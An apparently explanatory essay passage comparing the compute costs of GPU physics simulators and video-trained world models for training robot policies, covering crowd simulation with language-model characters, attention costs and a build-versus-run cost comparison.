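A GPU is slow at simulating one robot but fast at simulating many, because it applies the same operation to all of them at once. In tests by Al-Hafez and colleagues, a single G1 robot ran at 402 control steps a second on a GPU and 1,126 on a CPU. With 8,192 copies, the same GPU reached 377,642 steps a second. Each step covered 0.02 seconds, so the GPU simulated more than two hours of movement every second, summed across all the copies.

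MuJoCo Warp saves further time by storing the robot's fixed description once and giving each copy only its own changing state. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also records the sequence of GPU operations for a step and replays it, so the CPU does not have to reissue each instruction.

Newton, an open-source engine, offers MuJoCo Warp alongside solvers for cloth and granular materials. Nvidia's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* reports that it is up to 65% faster than PhysX, Nvidia's older engine, at simulating a robot hand turning objects. Isaac Lab combines an engine with cameras, rewards and the other parts of a training environment. In *Isaac Lab*, Mittal, Roth and colleagues (2025) report speeds that include the time spent updating the policy. *FALCON-S* (2026) describes a simulator that needs less computation, for an aircraft that flies close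 to the ground, with no joints or piles of objects to resolve.

| Scene | Engine | Hardware | Steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft | FALCON-S | one RTX 4090 | 19.5 million |
| Arm opening a drawer, with learning | Isaac Lab | eight RTX Pro 6000 | over 1.6 million |
| Arm and hand lifting an object, with learning | Isaac Lab | eight RTX Pro 6000 | over 900,000 |
| Humanoid whose body parts can all collide | MuJoCo Warp | one RTX 4090 | 378,000 |
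| Pushing a soft object | CRESSim-Neo | one RTX 4090 | 8,860 |

The table gives only orders of magnitude because the time step and hardware differ between rows. The values span a factor of about two thousand, mostly because of differences in contact and deformation.

Alloy, which Argon Robotics released in November 2026, simulates robots, cloth, cables, liquids and sand in one scene. It assigns each object to a solver for its material, with MuJoCo Warp handling the robots (Gupta and Rohilla, 2026). When a gripper touches a towel, for example, each solver calculates its own side of the contact, and the two exchange positions and forces several times per control period. Alloy sets the interval between exchanges by the √(m/k) rule, so a stiff contact between light objects needs frequent exchanges. If the two sides drift apart in one copy of the scene, Alloy recalculates the period for that copy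 with shorter steps.

Simulations of liquids and cloth also gain less from running parallel copies. On an Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre card, going from one copy to 64 raised Alloy's total output about 39-fold for a robot arm, 20-fold for a cotton sheet and 13-fold for pouring a glass of water.

Gupta and Rohilla asked coding agents that had never seen Alloy to install an early version and train policies on a single L4, a small GPU. A four-legged robot learned to walk with 95% success in 4.1 minutes. Lifting a cable took about 15 minutes to reach 94.5%, and pouring water took 38.5 minutes to reach 92%. All the success rates were measured in simulation, and the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

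### The number of possible poses

If each joint can take ten positions, a seven-joint arm has 10⁷ configurations and a 29-joint humanoid has 10²⁹. The G1 is a humanoid of this size, since *WarpSAC* (2026) lists 29 outputs for its policy. At the speeds above, MuJoCo Warp could compute one step from each of the arm's configurations in about three seconds, but doing the same for the humanoid would take about eight million billion years.

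A simulator calculates only the configurations that a rollout visits, so the explosion in possible configurations doesn't raise the step cost. It could raise the experience cost if a policy had to visit a fixed share of them to learn. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained one G1 policy to imitate 40 recorded human movements in 153 million simulator steps, which took about 50 minutes on one GPU. Across three training runs, the policy failed on two, none and one of the 40 movements, though it had visited fewer than one in 10²⁰ of the possible configurations. Their method, SuperMimic, also lets the policy practise inside a learned model, but even a thousand times as many steps there would cover only a tiny fraction of the configurations.

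A policy that already stands can learn to walk without trying most configurations, because they are useless for walking. Learning also proceeds by small changes. In a smooth problem, a program can find which way to adjust 29 joints by nudging each one separately, which takes 30 trials including the starting point, instead of 10²⁹. A neural network also applies what it learns in one pose to similar poses. Noise and delayed consequences raise the number of trials well above 30, but they do not by themselves make it grow exponentially with the number of joints.

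Whether the number of attempts a policy needs grows exponentially with the number of joints depends on the reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when a plug is fully in its socket, and random movement has a one-in-ten chance of setting each joint correctly. A policy with six joints to set would succeed about once in a million attempts. With 29 joints, it would almost never succeed, so it would have nothing to learn from. Developers avoid this by rewarding partial progress or giving the policy a recorded movement to follow, but both add to the work of authoring the task. The same difficulty arises in a video-trained world model, because a policy that practises there also has to succeed by chance before it can improve.

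He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model*, measured how the compute needed to gather experience grows for an arm that handles objects. The policy has to make an object follow a given path, and it earns a reward at every step for staying close. They varied the number of paths separately from the number of contact patterns, such as sliding across a table and then tipping on an edge. For the standard method, which runs PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, inside a physics simulator, compute grew much less than proportionally. It rose 18-fold for a thousandfold increase in paths and 5.5-fold for a sixteenfold increase in contact patterns.

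### Where the compute goes in a training run

He and colleagues also broke down the compute that PPO needed to reach a fixed success rate on 10,000 generated paths plus others taken from human videos:

| Part of the PPO run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Calculating the physics | 12 |
| Drawing camera images, turning them into 3D points and running the policy | 1,856 |
| Updating the policy | 240 |

Physics accounts for about 0.6% of the total, or 12 of 2,108 GPU-hours. This is consistent with the team's other measurements, since the run took 17.8 billion simulator steps and the physics engine alone runs 400,000 steps a second, which comes to a little over 12 hours. If the physics had taken a hundred times as long, the whole run would have used about 56% more GPU-hours. An argument about degrees of freedom therefore concerns only a small part of this run's computing time.

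The middle row combines three kinds of work, so it does not show how much of the compute goes to drawing. But Mittal and colleagues found that drawing usually takes more compute than physics when a policy learns from cameras. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a single humanoid scene ran at 360 to 550 control steps a second without cameras and 210 to 278 with three, each producing an image of only 84 by 84 pixels. Alloy drew about 71,000 depth images a second at 64 by 64 pixels and about 4,100 at 256 by 256, so sixteen times as many pixels took about seventeen times as long. The time spent drawing does not depend on how many joints the robot has.

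Soft materials can shift most of the training time to the simulator. Ou and colleagues found that training on their heavier tasks ran at nearly the speed of simulation alone. The study by He and colleagues excluded soft materials and used one arm and mostly one rigid object on a table.

The paper's own method, ObjMimic, reached the same success rate in 207 GPU-hours, about a tenth of PPO's total. It learns a model of contact from the physics simulator and trains the policy inside that model. The model represents the object as 64 patches of 3D points. Wherever a patch is near the gripper or the table, the model predicts a contact force that obeys the limits on pushing and friction, then moves the object according to the laws of motion. Because the model is a neural network, ObjMimic can calculate directly how a small change in an action would affect the reward, whereas PPO estimates this from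 many trials.

Such calculations can give the wrong direction when a contact is about to stick or slip, so the team tested small changes of action in the real simulator during about 2% of steps and trained another network to predict where the model's answers were reliable. Without this check, success on new combinations of contact patterns fell from 57.8% to 44.7%. The team also retrained the policies in a simulated copy of a real arm, then ran them on the arm without any training on it. ObjMimic's policy succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at tasks such as inserting a plug and opening a drawer, and the PPO policy succeeded in 22.

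The learned model is only about four times as fast as the physics engine, and that speedup could have saved at most nine of PPO's 2,108 hours. ObjMimic saved time mainly because it needed 1.4 billion simulator steps instead of 17.8 billion, and because the 38.1 billion steps it imagined required no pictures, since the patches move with the object. A video-trained world model has to generate a picture, or a compressed code for one, at every step, so it has to do much of the work that made PPO's run take so long.

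## What an action can reveal, and why people are hard to simulate

An engineer can count joints and contacts. De Witte's third premise is that compute rises steeply with the information each action reveals, but he gives no unit for that information, only the example of the caller in the station who shouts "water" or "fire".

Information theory offers a quantity that fits his wording fairly well. It is a reconstruction, since De Witte gave no formula. The mutual information between an action A and the next state S′, given the present state s, is

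I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | s, A).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers. The first term is the uncertainty about what happens next when the action is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is how much the action reveals about what happens next.

Suppose the caller is equally likely to shout "fire" or "water", and "fire" always empties the hall while "water" never does. Her call then reveals one bit about the outcome. If the crowd ignores half the shouts of "fire", her call reveals 0.31 bits. If everybody always reacts but she calls "fire" only once in a thousand times, her call reveals about 0.011 bits on average, even though the rare shout still empties the hall. The quantity measures how well the action predicts the outcome, not how many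 people move.

An action chosen from N options can reveal at most log₂ N bits of information. Pressing one of four keys reveals at most 2 bits. A ten-word sentence from a 10,000-word vocabulary reveals at most 10 × log₂ 10,000, or about 133 bits, though real speech carries much less because most strings of words are nonsense.

Researchers use a close relative of this quantity, called empowerment, to measure how much influence an agent has over its surroundings. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) defines it as the most information that actions could carry about outcomes under any mix of actions. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions do the same thing, choosing evenly among them reveals less than a tenth of a bit about the outcome, but the agent's empowerment is one full bit because it can bring about two different outcomes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model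 Agents* (2025) comes closest to the reconstruction above. It averages the mutual information over the states an agent visits, but uses a state some steps ahead instead of the next one.

The number of bits in an action does not determine how much compute it takes to simulate the effects. If a seven-joint arm receives a 16-bit command for each motor, its action contains 112 bits, nearly as many as the ten-word sentence. A physics simulator does much the same arithmetic whichever command the arm receives. The sentence's effects are harder to simulate because no equation determines how people respond to "fire" in the way the equations of motion determine what a torque does.

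### The tree of possible futures

Each action leads to a situation in which somebody acts again, so the possible futures form a tree. With b choices at each of T decisions, the tree has bᵀ paths. Four keys give about a million sequences after ten presses and about a trillion after twenty. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word strings, and 10⁸⁰ combinations of one string and a ten-word reply.

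A rollout follows only one path, as with the forty commuters who could each go left or right, so twenty key presses take twenty steps of work. A world model has to learn to choose one path. McCormick and De Witte give the example of a car that might turn into either of two lanes. A network trained only to minimise its average error predicts a car driving between the lanes, so developers use methods that sample one outcome.

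The number of rollouts needed depends on their purpose. Suppose the delivery robot bumps into somebody in about 1% of rollouts. Its owner can measure that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points (one standard error) from 2,500 rollouts, whether the tree has a million paths or 10⁴⁰. Rare events require more rollouts. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 rollouts, the owner needs about 30,000. A programmer can reduce that number by starting some rollouts with a rare event, such as a shout of "fire", but only if they have thought of that event.

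A policy would have to practise every path only if each one needed its own response. "Excuse me", "sorry, can I get past" and "mind your backs" all mean that the robot should move aside. If the robot has 20 useful responses, choosing among them takes about 4.3 bits, however varied the language it hears. The amount of experience a policy needs therefore grows with the number of situations that require different responses, and with how rarely they occur, but not necessarily with the size of the tree.

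### Who writes the responses

The premise is strongest for the work of writing responses. Suppose a programmer wants commuters to respond to 50 remarks, with ten kinds of listener in five kinds of situation. That takes 2,500 responses, or 125,000 if each also depends on the previous remark. A computer can look one up almost instantly, but hardly anyone could write them all.

The football match in McCormick and De Witte's essay presents the same difficulty. A fan brings a home-made flag, the stadium starts a song about it, some people jump with their children, and an old couple sits in silence. Driving simulators can be unrealistic when their designers don't think of such behaviour. *HABIT* (2025), a test of self-driving software with more varied pedestrians, describes earlier work in the CARLA simulator in which pedestrians kept to fixed paths, did not avoid collisions and sometimes passed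 through solid objects.

De Witte told the games podcast Naavik (2025) that interaction between people is very hard to simulate because people are so unpredictable, and that videos already contain the data. Unpredictable behavior is easy to program with random numbers, but getting the odds right is hard. McCormick and De Witte make a similar distinction between the randomness of a dice roll and the ignorance of a model that can't predict that red follows yellow because its training data included no traffic lights. A programmer who doesn't know what share of commuters would run from a shout of "fire" has the second problem. Recordings can help, but they need not be video. The traffic models, for example, learned from recorded tracks.

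### Smoke, pillars and intentions

When someone shouts "Fire" in a hall, people leave because the caller may have seen something they haven't. De Witte's phrase could also refer to the information an action reveals about what others cannot see. Anyone predicting the scene from camera images also has incomplete information, because smoke and pillars can block the view and people's intentions aren't directly visible.

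Suppose 80% of commuters who walk behind a pillar keep going and 20% stop to check their phones. Of those who keep going, 95% reappear within three seconds. If a woman walks behind the pillar and hasn't reappeared after three seconds, the probability that she stopped has risen from 20% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83%. Working this out requires remembering when she went behind the pillar.

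A physics simulator stores the woman's position and keeps moving her while she is out of sight. A video-trained world model needs a memory, or she may vanish. The policy needs a memory in either kind of practice world, because its only view is through the robot's camera.

De Witte showed Latent Space a clip in which his company's world model received one second of game video and the player's recorded actions, then generated the rest. The player entered a cloud of smoke and came out in the right place. This is good evidence that the model can track the player's position, which the recorded actions largely determine. Tracking a second player who moves unseen through the smoke would be harder, and De Witte told Naavik in late 2025 that worlds with several players remained unsolved.

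He also gave Naavik an example of how much context a model may need. If you pass somebody in the first second of a generated street and return two minutes later, the model needs two minutes and one second of video to put that person back. At 20 frames a second, that is 2,420 frames, compared with 20 for the second of video in the smoke clip. De Witte suggested that a model may not need the full two minutes, because it could discard frames that add nothing new.

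Video doesn't show a person's intentions directly, however many frames there are. A man standing by the ticket gates may be waiting for a friend or about to run for a train. A simulator's author has to give him a purpose, which the program can then store. A video-trained model has to infer one from how he stands and moves, and nothing guarantees that the purpose will stay the same from one generated moment to the next.

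### Characters driven by a language model

Developers no longer have to write every response. A language model can read a description of what a character sees and hears and choose what the character does, while an ordinary simulator moves the body. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) explains that crowd movement is difficult for language models not specially trained for it, so most such systems leave walking and navigation to older methods or to models trained for the purpose.

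Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, built something similar to McCormick and De Witte's stadium. They worked for 16 months with a university's emergency planners and simulated a graduation ceremony with about 13,000 people. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose each person's destination from a list of 12 and wrote their messages to family and friends. Simple rules moved people and slowed them down in dense crowds. The language model ran only for people who were deciding, not for those already walking.

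The planners judged that the simulated crowd matched what they knew of an ordinary ceremony, then used it to compare emergency plans. In the simulation, opening one extra exit shortened the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, a figure that remains untested because no real emergency took place. An earlier version contained only students and the volunteer coordinators who would guide them out. Watching the real ceremony, the team found that more than half of those present were family or friends, and that students looking for them caused the worst congestion. The language model could generate behaviour for the characters it was given, but the researchers had to find out which people to include.

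Conversation was harder to check than movement. The project had begun with a simulation of 100 students spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The planners doubted that it was useful because they had no record of real conversations to compare it with.

*LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tests De Witte's example more directly, using a fire alert. It placed 600 characters in a model of a real office inside the Unity game engine. Each character received up to five increasingly serious alerts, and a language model chose whether the character would evacuate, carry on or panic. The simulation paused while the model answered. Most of the characters who left did so after the second or third alert, which is plausible. Other results are less plausible. The prompts gave each character either a neutral personality or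 one strong trait and the opposite of four others, and only 20% of the extraverts left. One stayed at its desk amid thick smoke and flames because it was comfortable and didn't want to lose its work. In a separate trial, agreeable characters always helped panicking colleagues and conscientious ones always refused. Calzolari and colleagues leave comparison with real evacuations to future work.

Other systems limit what each character can learn. In *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (2026), a shout reaches only pedestrians within hearing range, and each listener's language model weighs it as uncertain evidence against what that pedestrian has seen and remembers. In *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026), smoke shrinks a character's field of view. A character with little trust in the authorities may also ignore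 a first warning until the smoke comes close.

The compute these characters need rises with the information in an action, but not exponentially. Doubling the length of a sentence doubles its maximum information and roughly doubles the text each listener's model must process, even though it squares the number of possible sentences. The size of the crowd matters more, because the number of messages to process grows with its square unless hearing range limits it. If all forty commuters speak once and everyone hears everyone, the models must process 40 × 39 = 1,560 messages.

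*CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) simulates residents of Tokyo who plan their days, choose shops and meet friends, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini making their decisions. Simulating one day costs $6.76 per 1,000 residents, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the population. The residents move between connected places on a map, without a physics engine, and make far fewer decisions than people avoiding a robot.

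Using the simulated station to train a policy would cost more. Suppose each of the forty commuters consults the language model once per simulated second and uses 500 tokens (word fragments) each time. At CityReal's average price of about 35 cents per million tokens, a simulated hour would cost about $25. A training run of 100 million steps, each a tenth of a second long, would cost about $69,000. If commuters consulted the model only once a minute and followed simple rules in between, the run would cost about $1,150.

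Smaller models can cut such bills. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that language models control, reports that a 27-billion-parameter model running on one GPU matched GPT-6 Astra's 96.7% success rate on real tasks, at $0.29 a task instead of $4.87. Setting up a scene is getting easier too. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for up to 100,000 characters in which users describe a social scenario in ordinary language instead of writing code. *SimWorld* (2025) lets language models act through open-ended instructions inside Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine with realistic physics.

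Plausible behaviour can still be wrong on average. Before calibration, the way CityReal's residents divided their time diverged from a Japanese national survey about 40 times as much, on a standard measure, as it did afterwards. Calibrating the whole population was a one-time cost of about $248, but it required survey data. Bougie and colleagues warn that fitting averages can suppress rare but realistic behaviour, which is a serious weakness if the simulation is meant to prepare a robot for emergencies such as a fire.

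### Where the premise matters

Much robot work involves no conversation and few surprises. When an arm inserts plugs, there is nobody nearby to react to it, and the plug's response to a push follows from mechanics. Some information is still hidden, such as the weight of a sealed parcel, but a programmer can account for this by drawing a different weight for each rollout. The third premise is therefore weak in a fenced-off factory cell and much stronger in a station, a street or a home.

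Video has limits in those places too. Footage of an evacuation shows what one crowd did after one shout, but rarely what the same crowd would have done if the caller had said "water". A model also has to receive the words before it can respond to them. De Witte's company, General Intuition, is starting with the actions a game controller allows, which do not include his own example. He told Latent Space that he expected speech to become another kind of action later.

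## Whether a video world model's cost is really fixed

De Witte's fourth premise is that the difficulty of simulating crowds, joints or conversation doesn't make a world model slower. His essay with McCormick describes a single forward pass that uses the same compute for an empty station as for a full one. But most video models run their network many times for each frame, and the number of runs is only one of the choices that determine how much compute they use.

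### How a model makes a frame

Wan, Alibaba's family of open video models, is a good example because its developers have published the details. Wan takes no actions as input, but a world model built on it would do almost the same arithmetic.

An encoder network first compresses the video, turning each block of 8 by 8 pixels across four consecutive frames into 16 numbers. The main network then joins four neighbouring blocks into one token, a patch of video that it handles as a unit. Each token covers 16 by 16 pixels across four frames and holds 64 numbers. A picture 832 pixels wide and 480 high is 52 tokens across and 30 down, so one compressed frame has 1,560 tokens.

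To generate the next compressed frame, the program fills its tokens with random numbers. The network reads these tokens along with those of earlier frames (and, in a world model, the action) and estimates a slightly less noisy version of the new frame. The program feeds that version back in and repeats the process, often about 50 times, until the frame is clear. A decoder network then turns the tokens into pixels.

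In each of those runs, the tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which compares every token with all the tokens visible to it and gathers information from the relevant ones. This lets the token for a patch showing a commuter's hand include information from the patch showing her suitcase. The layer then processes each token separately.

The cost of generating a video is

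cost = F × T × S × c,

where F is the number of compressed frames, T the tokens in each, S the number of denoising steps, and c the cost of one token in one step. That last quantity is roughly

c = W + 2 × L × d × N.

W is the number of weights in the network, and it appears because each token uses nearly all of them once. L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network uses internally for each token, and N is how many tokens each one can attend to. The 2 is there because attention does one set of multiplications to compare tokens and another to gather information from them.

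Wan's larger model has about 14 billion weights, 40 layers and a d of 5,120. If a token attends only to the 1,560 tokens of its own frame, the attention term is about 0.64 billion, so c is about 14.6 billion multiplications. With 50 steps, a compressed frame takes about 1.1 quadrillion multiplications. Wan's video runs at 16 frames a second, or four compressed frames a second, so each second of video takes about 4.6 quadrillion. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, can do about 500 trillion a second at best, so it would need about nine seconds to generate each second of video.

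Real-time models mostly avoid this by reducing S. A developer can train a second network to do in four steps what the first did in 50, which would cut the nine seconds to about 0.7.

The formula has no term for the number of commuters or joints in a scene, or for the words somebody might shout. In *VDAWorld* (2025), O'Mahony, Cipolla and Tewari of the University of Cambridge argue against video models but accept that they incur a "large, fixed cost" to generate pixels, while a physics simulator's run time grows with the complexity of the scene. But the cost is fixed only for a given picture size, number of denoising steps and length of memory.

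### Remembering the woman behind the pillar

To keep track of the woman behind the pillar, a video-trained world model has to process the frames in which she was last visible, which raises N. The compute a physics simulator needs to keep track of her does not grow with time.

In Wan's format, the 2,420 frames of De Witte's two-minute street example are 605 compressed frames, or about 944,000 tokens. Keeping them all in memory would raise the attention term to about 387 billion multiplications per token, 28 times the 14 billion for the weights. c would be about 17 billion with one second of memory and about 400 billion with two minutes and one second, so each new frame would take 23 times as much computation. The network would also have to store about 770 gigabytes of intermediate results for the old tokens, more than five times what an Nvidia H200 can hold.

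The developers of these models describe the same problem. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a Google DeepMind world model that generates scenes a user can walk around in. They say that the model has to take account of a growing past for each frame, and that its visual memory lasts up to about a minute.

The model in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) discards its oldest compressed frames once its memory reaches a set length, so the computation per frame stays constant however long the rollout runs. It ran stably for more than ten minutes, but it keeps no record of anything that left the camera's view before the oldest frame still in memory. This matters little on a tabletop that is always in view, but more in a station.

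Compressing old frames, or discarding the uninformative ones as De Witte suggested, would ease the trade-off, but someone would still have to decide how much information about the past the model can lose.

Genie 4 adds a language model's computation to that of the video network. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the system in *Genie 4* on 27 October, with sound, more natural human movement and steering by Google's Gemini models. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*, the reasoning model Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene while it runs, breaks goals into steps, checks incoming frames to see whether each step succeeded, and changes the plan when the user intervenes. The language model presumably has more to do when more is happening, so a station where somebody has just shouted "fire" would need more planning than an empty meadow.

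### Thirty-eight fans to a token

If a camera is high enough to show all 60,000 fans in McCormick and De Witte's stadium, an 832 by 480 picture has fewer than seven pixels per fan. With 1,560 tokens, each one covers about 38 fans. A token has only 64 numbers to describe those fans over four frames, which is fewer than two numbers per fan.

The network will still draw a crowd in the same time as an empty pitch, because it treats the crowd as a texture. It does not work out that the man in row 12 has seen the flag and is about to nudge his daughter. McCormick and De Witte compare this with a simulator that works out every fan's behaviour separately, so the two systems are doing different jobs. A game developer who painted the far stand as a moving pattern would also get a fixed compute time.

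Giving every fan a token would take 60,000 tokens per compressed frame. The compute for the weights would rise 38-fold and the compute for attention about 1,500-fold, because attention compares every token with every other. In total, each denoising step would take about 100 times as much compute. A world model that represents people one by one would therefore also compare every pair, which is the essay's objection to simulators. Developers can limit attention to nearby tokens, much as a simulator's grid limits collision checks to neighbours, and compute would then grow roughly in proportion to the crowd.

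In practice no robot needs to see 60,000 people. If the delivery robot's forty commuters filled the picture, each would have 39 tokens, which is plenty. Whether a network keeps the details that matter and drops the rest depends on its training, and in large part on the video it learns from.

Having enough tokens doesn't guarantee that the characters behave properly. One example scene on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page is a packed Japanese railway station in the 1980s, with passengers boarding and waiting along the platform. The same page lists complex interactions among several independent agents as an unsolved research problem, as the Genie 3 announcement did fourteen months earlier. De Witte's argument depends most on this case. Genie can draw the crowd without extra work for each person, but its developers do not yet trust it to get their interactions right.

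### Collisions inside one frame

Detail can also be lost when many events happen in sequence. Suppose the delivery robot bumps a parked luggage trolley, which rolls into a second, which hits a third, and so on through ten trolleys in a quarter of a second. Where the tenth one ends up depends on the angle of each earlier collision. A simulator that handles the collisions in order does ten calculations. For twenty trolleys, it does twenty and takes about twice as long.

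A video model that covers the quarter-second with one compressed frame does the same amount of computation for ten trolleys, twenty or none. A 40-layer network with four denoising steps applies 160 layers in sequence, so it may well be able to handle ten collisions. But the number of layers doesn't grow with the number of trolleys, and past some number of collisions the network has to estimate the outcome from how such pile-ups usually look.

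Complexity theory gives the guess a firmer basis. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer can compute only what a certain kind of shallow circuit can, if its number of layers is fixed and its arithmetic precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that colliding balls can act as logic gates, so predicting where the balls go can amount to running an arbitrary computation. Complexity theorists widely believe that these shallow circuits cannot run every computation. If they are right, no such transformer can predict every sequence of collisions correctly as the sequences get longer, even if it has more tokens for larger scenes.

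The theorem covers only worst cases, so it doesn't show whether 160 layers are enough for a station. A model can also avoid the theorem's limit by generating many short frames instead of one long one and feeding each back in before it makes the next. This gives it as many sequential steps as it needs. Dividing the quarter-second into 25 frames would make the trolleys easier to follow but take 25 times as much compute. A physics simulator gains accuracy in the same way. It can also limit its compute, as the network does, by capping its corrections to the contact forces, but its answer will be rougher.

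Today's video models fail well before they reach their theoretical limits. O'Mahony and colleagues tested them on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. One step of the game needs almost no depth, because every square can check its neighbours at the same time. The researchers scored the predicted live squares from 0 to 1, penalising both missed squares and invented ones. Veo 3, a Google video model, scored 0.62 after one step and 0.18 after nine, and Wan2.2 went from 0.57 to 0.23. The test used only six starting patterns, and neither model had trained for the game. The result shows how quickly errors build up when a network has to learn an exact rule from a picture and a caption. A larger compute budget might not have helped.

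### Published speeds

The published figures for video-trained world models are fairly complete on frame rate but poor on hardware. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* gives the figures for DreamDojo, which Nvidia trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people and then trained further for each robot. A dash in the table means the source, either the developer's announcement or The Decoder's article, gives no figure.

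| World model | Frames a second | Picture | Hardware | Length of a stable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive World Simulator | 15 | 128 × 128 | one RTX 4090 | over 10 minutes |
| DreamDojo, real-time version | 10 | – | – | over a minute |
| Genie 3 | 24 | 720p | – | a few minutes |
| Genie 4 | real time | – | – | around a minute |

Only the top row gives enough information for a comparison with a physics engine. On the same model of graphics card, MuJoCo Warp ran 8,192 copies of a humanoid at a total of 378,000 control steps a second, about 25,000 times the learned model's 15 frames a second. Each frame covers a tenth of a second and each control step only a fiftieth, so MuJoCo Warp produced about 5,000 times as much simulated time per second.

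Even that comparison is unfair to the learned model, mainly because the model ran one scene for one user. With a single humanoid on the same card, the physics engine ran only 402 steps a second, producing simulated time about five times as fast as the network rather than 5,000 times. Wang and colleagues' network for one of their tasks takes up only 176 megabytes, so a card could probably run many copies at once, though each would add to the load.

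The figure for the humanoid also excludes the time to draw camera images, which the learned model produces anyway. The scenes differ too, since the Interactive World Simulator handles rope and piles of small objects being swept, while the humanoid is a set of rigid parts.

The comparison also favors the learned model because its frames are only 128 by 128 pixels, about a 24th the size of the 832 by 480 frame in the Wan example. The team also restricted the robot's movements in some tasks, for example to a flat plane when it pushed a block.

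The simulator runs at 15 frames a second, which is fast enough for a person to steer the simulated robot by hand and record demonstrations for a policy to copy. Wang and colleagues trained each policy on 100 such recordings, which the simulator can generate in an hour or less. At that speed, 100 million steps of reinforcement learning would take 77 days.

A learned model can run much faster without images, as Zhang and Negrut's soft-soil network did, but a model without them can't learn from ordinary video.

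### Writing a simulator for each scene

If most of the effort in simulation goes into writing the simulator, making that work easier changes the comparison as much as a faster network does. O'Mahony and colleagues built VDAWorld to test this. Given one picture and a caption, a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, writes a Python program that reconstructs the objects in the picture. The model also chooses a suitable kind of physics (rigid bodies, fluid or logical rules) and guesses the push or movement that starts the motion. After the program runs, the model looks at the resulting frames, along with a single image that records where and when anything moved, and corrects its code.

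With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the program, VDAWorld took 11 minutes on average for a scene from PhysicsIQ, a set of filmed physical events, while Wan2.2 took 30. For the Game of Life, VDAWorld took five minutes and made no mistakes, while Wan2.2 again took 30. These times cover the whole process, and running the finished program is a small part of it. The running time varied with the scene. The Game of Life ran about 100 times faster than scenes with complicated heat effects.

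Accuracy on PhysicsIQ was close. The benchmark compares where, when and how much things move in the prediction and in the real film, and gives a score out of 100. On a single attempt VDAWorld scored 37.3 and Wan2.2 scored 36.8. With the best of three attempts the gap was 49.7 to 46.2. The average conceals a split by subject:

| One attempt | Solid objects | Fluids | Heat | Magnetism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
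| VDAWorld | 42.6 | 29.1 | 17.4 | 22.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 39.2 | 39.5 | 23.6 | 11.3 |

The written simulators did better where the equations are simple and the objects are easy to pick out, while the video model did better with liquids and heat, where the program has to represent something without clear edges. O'Mahony and colleagues left out the benchmark's optics scenes because their method discards appearance.

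They also wrote 40 school mechanics problems, such as pendulums and colliding pucks, and asked where the objects would be after a few seconds. VDAWorld's average error was 75 pixels, compared with 227 for Wan2.2 and 133 for Gemini answering directly without a simulation. The captions supplied the masses, speeds and friction, which a physics program needs and an ordinary photograph of a station would not provide.

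Writing the simulation code still depends on a capable model with good tools. With the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash, the PhysicsIQ score fell by a fifth. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the code from only the picture and caption, without vision tools or a chance to revise, the score fell by more than half. If the model misreads the picture, the simulation is consistent but describes the wrong scene.

For the stadium and the station, VDAWorld addresses only part of McCormick and De Witte's complaint. A programmer no longer has to build the trolleys and the pillars, but the program would still need some description of how commuters behave.

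### When one method becomes cheaper than the other

A developer pays to build a practice world once, and again each time a policy uses it. For either method,

total cost = building cost + number of rollouts × cost per rollout.

If the learned model is cheaper to build but dearer to run, it is the better buy up to

n* = (B_sim − B_learned) ÷ (c_learned − c_sim)

rollouts, where B is the building cost and c the cost per rollout. Past that number the physics simulator is cheaper.

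For each of Wang and colleagues' tasks, one person spent about six hours recording robot movements, and training took about 18 hours on one H200. If the person costs $50 an hour and the H200 $3, the learned model costs about $350 to build. A rollout of 200 steps takes 13 seconds on an RTX 4090, which costs about a fifth of a cent at 50 cents an hour. Suppose an engineer would need a week, costing $3,000, to model the same rope, clips and mug in a physics engine, where rollouts would cost next to nothing. The learned model would then be cheaper up to about 1.4 million rollouts.

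A hundred demonstrations are far below that number, so the learned model is much cheaper. The standard method in the robot-arm study by He and colleagues needed 17.8 billion steps. Reinforcement learning on that scale would take 89 million rollouts and cost about $165,000 in the learned model. If a coding model could build the simulator for $300, the simulator would be cheaper at any number of rollouts.

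When the physics is slow to simulate, the positions reverse, and the learned model takes less computing per rollout. Leaving out the training of the network, the 53 hours of computing behind Zhang and Negrut's soil recordings would have been enough for only about 1,900 direct rollouts of 15 seconds each, or eight hours of driving. Their tracked-vehicle policy practised for 114 days. So a learned model can take less computing overall when a policy needs very few rollouts or when it needs a great many, depending on which method takes more computing per rollout.

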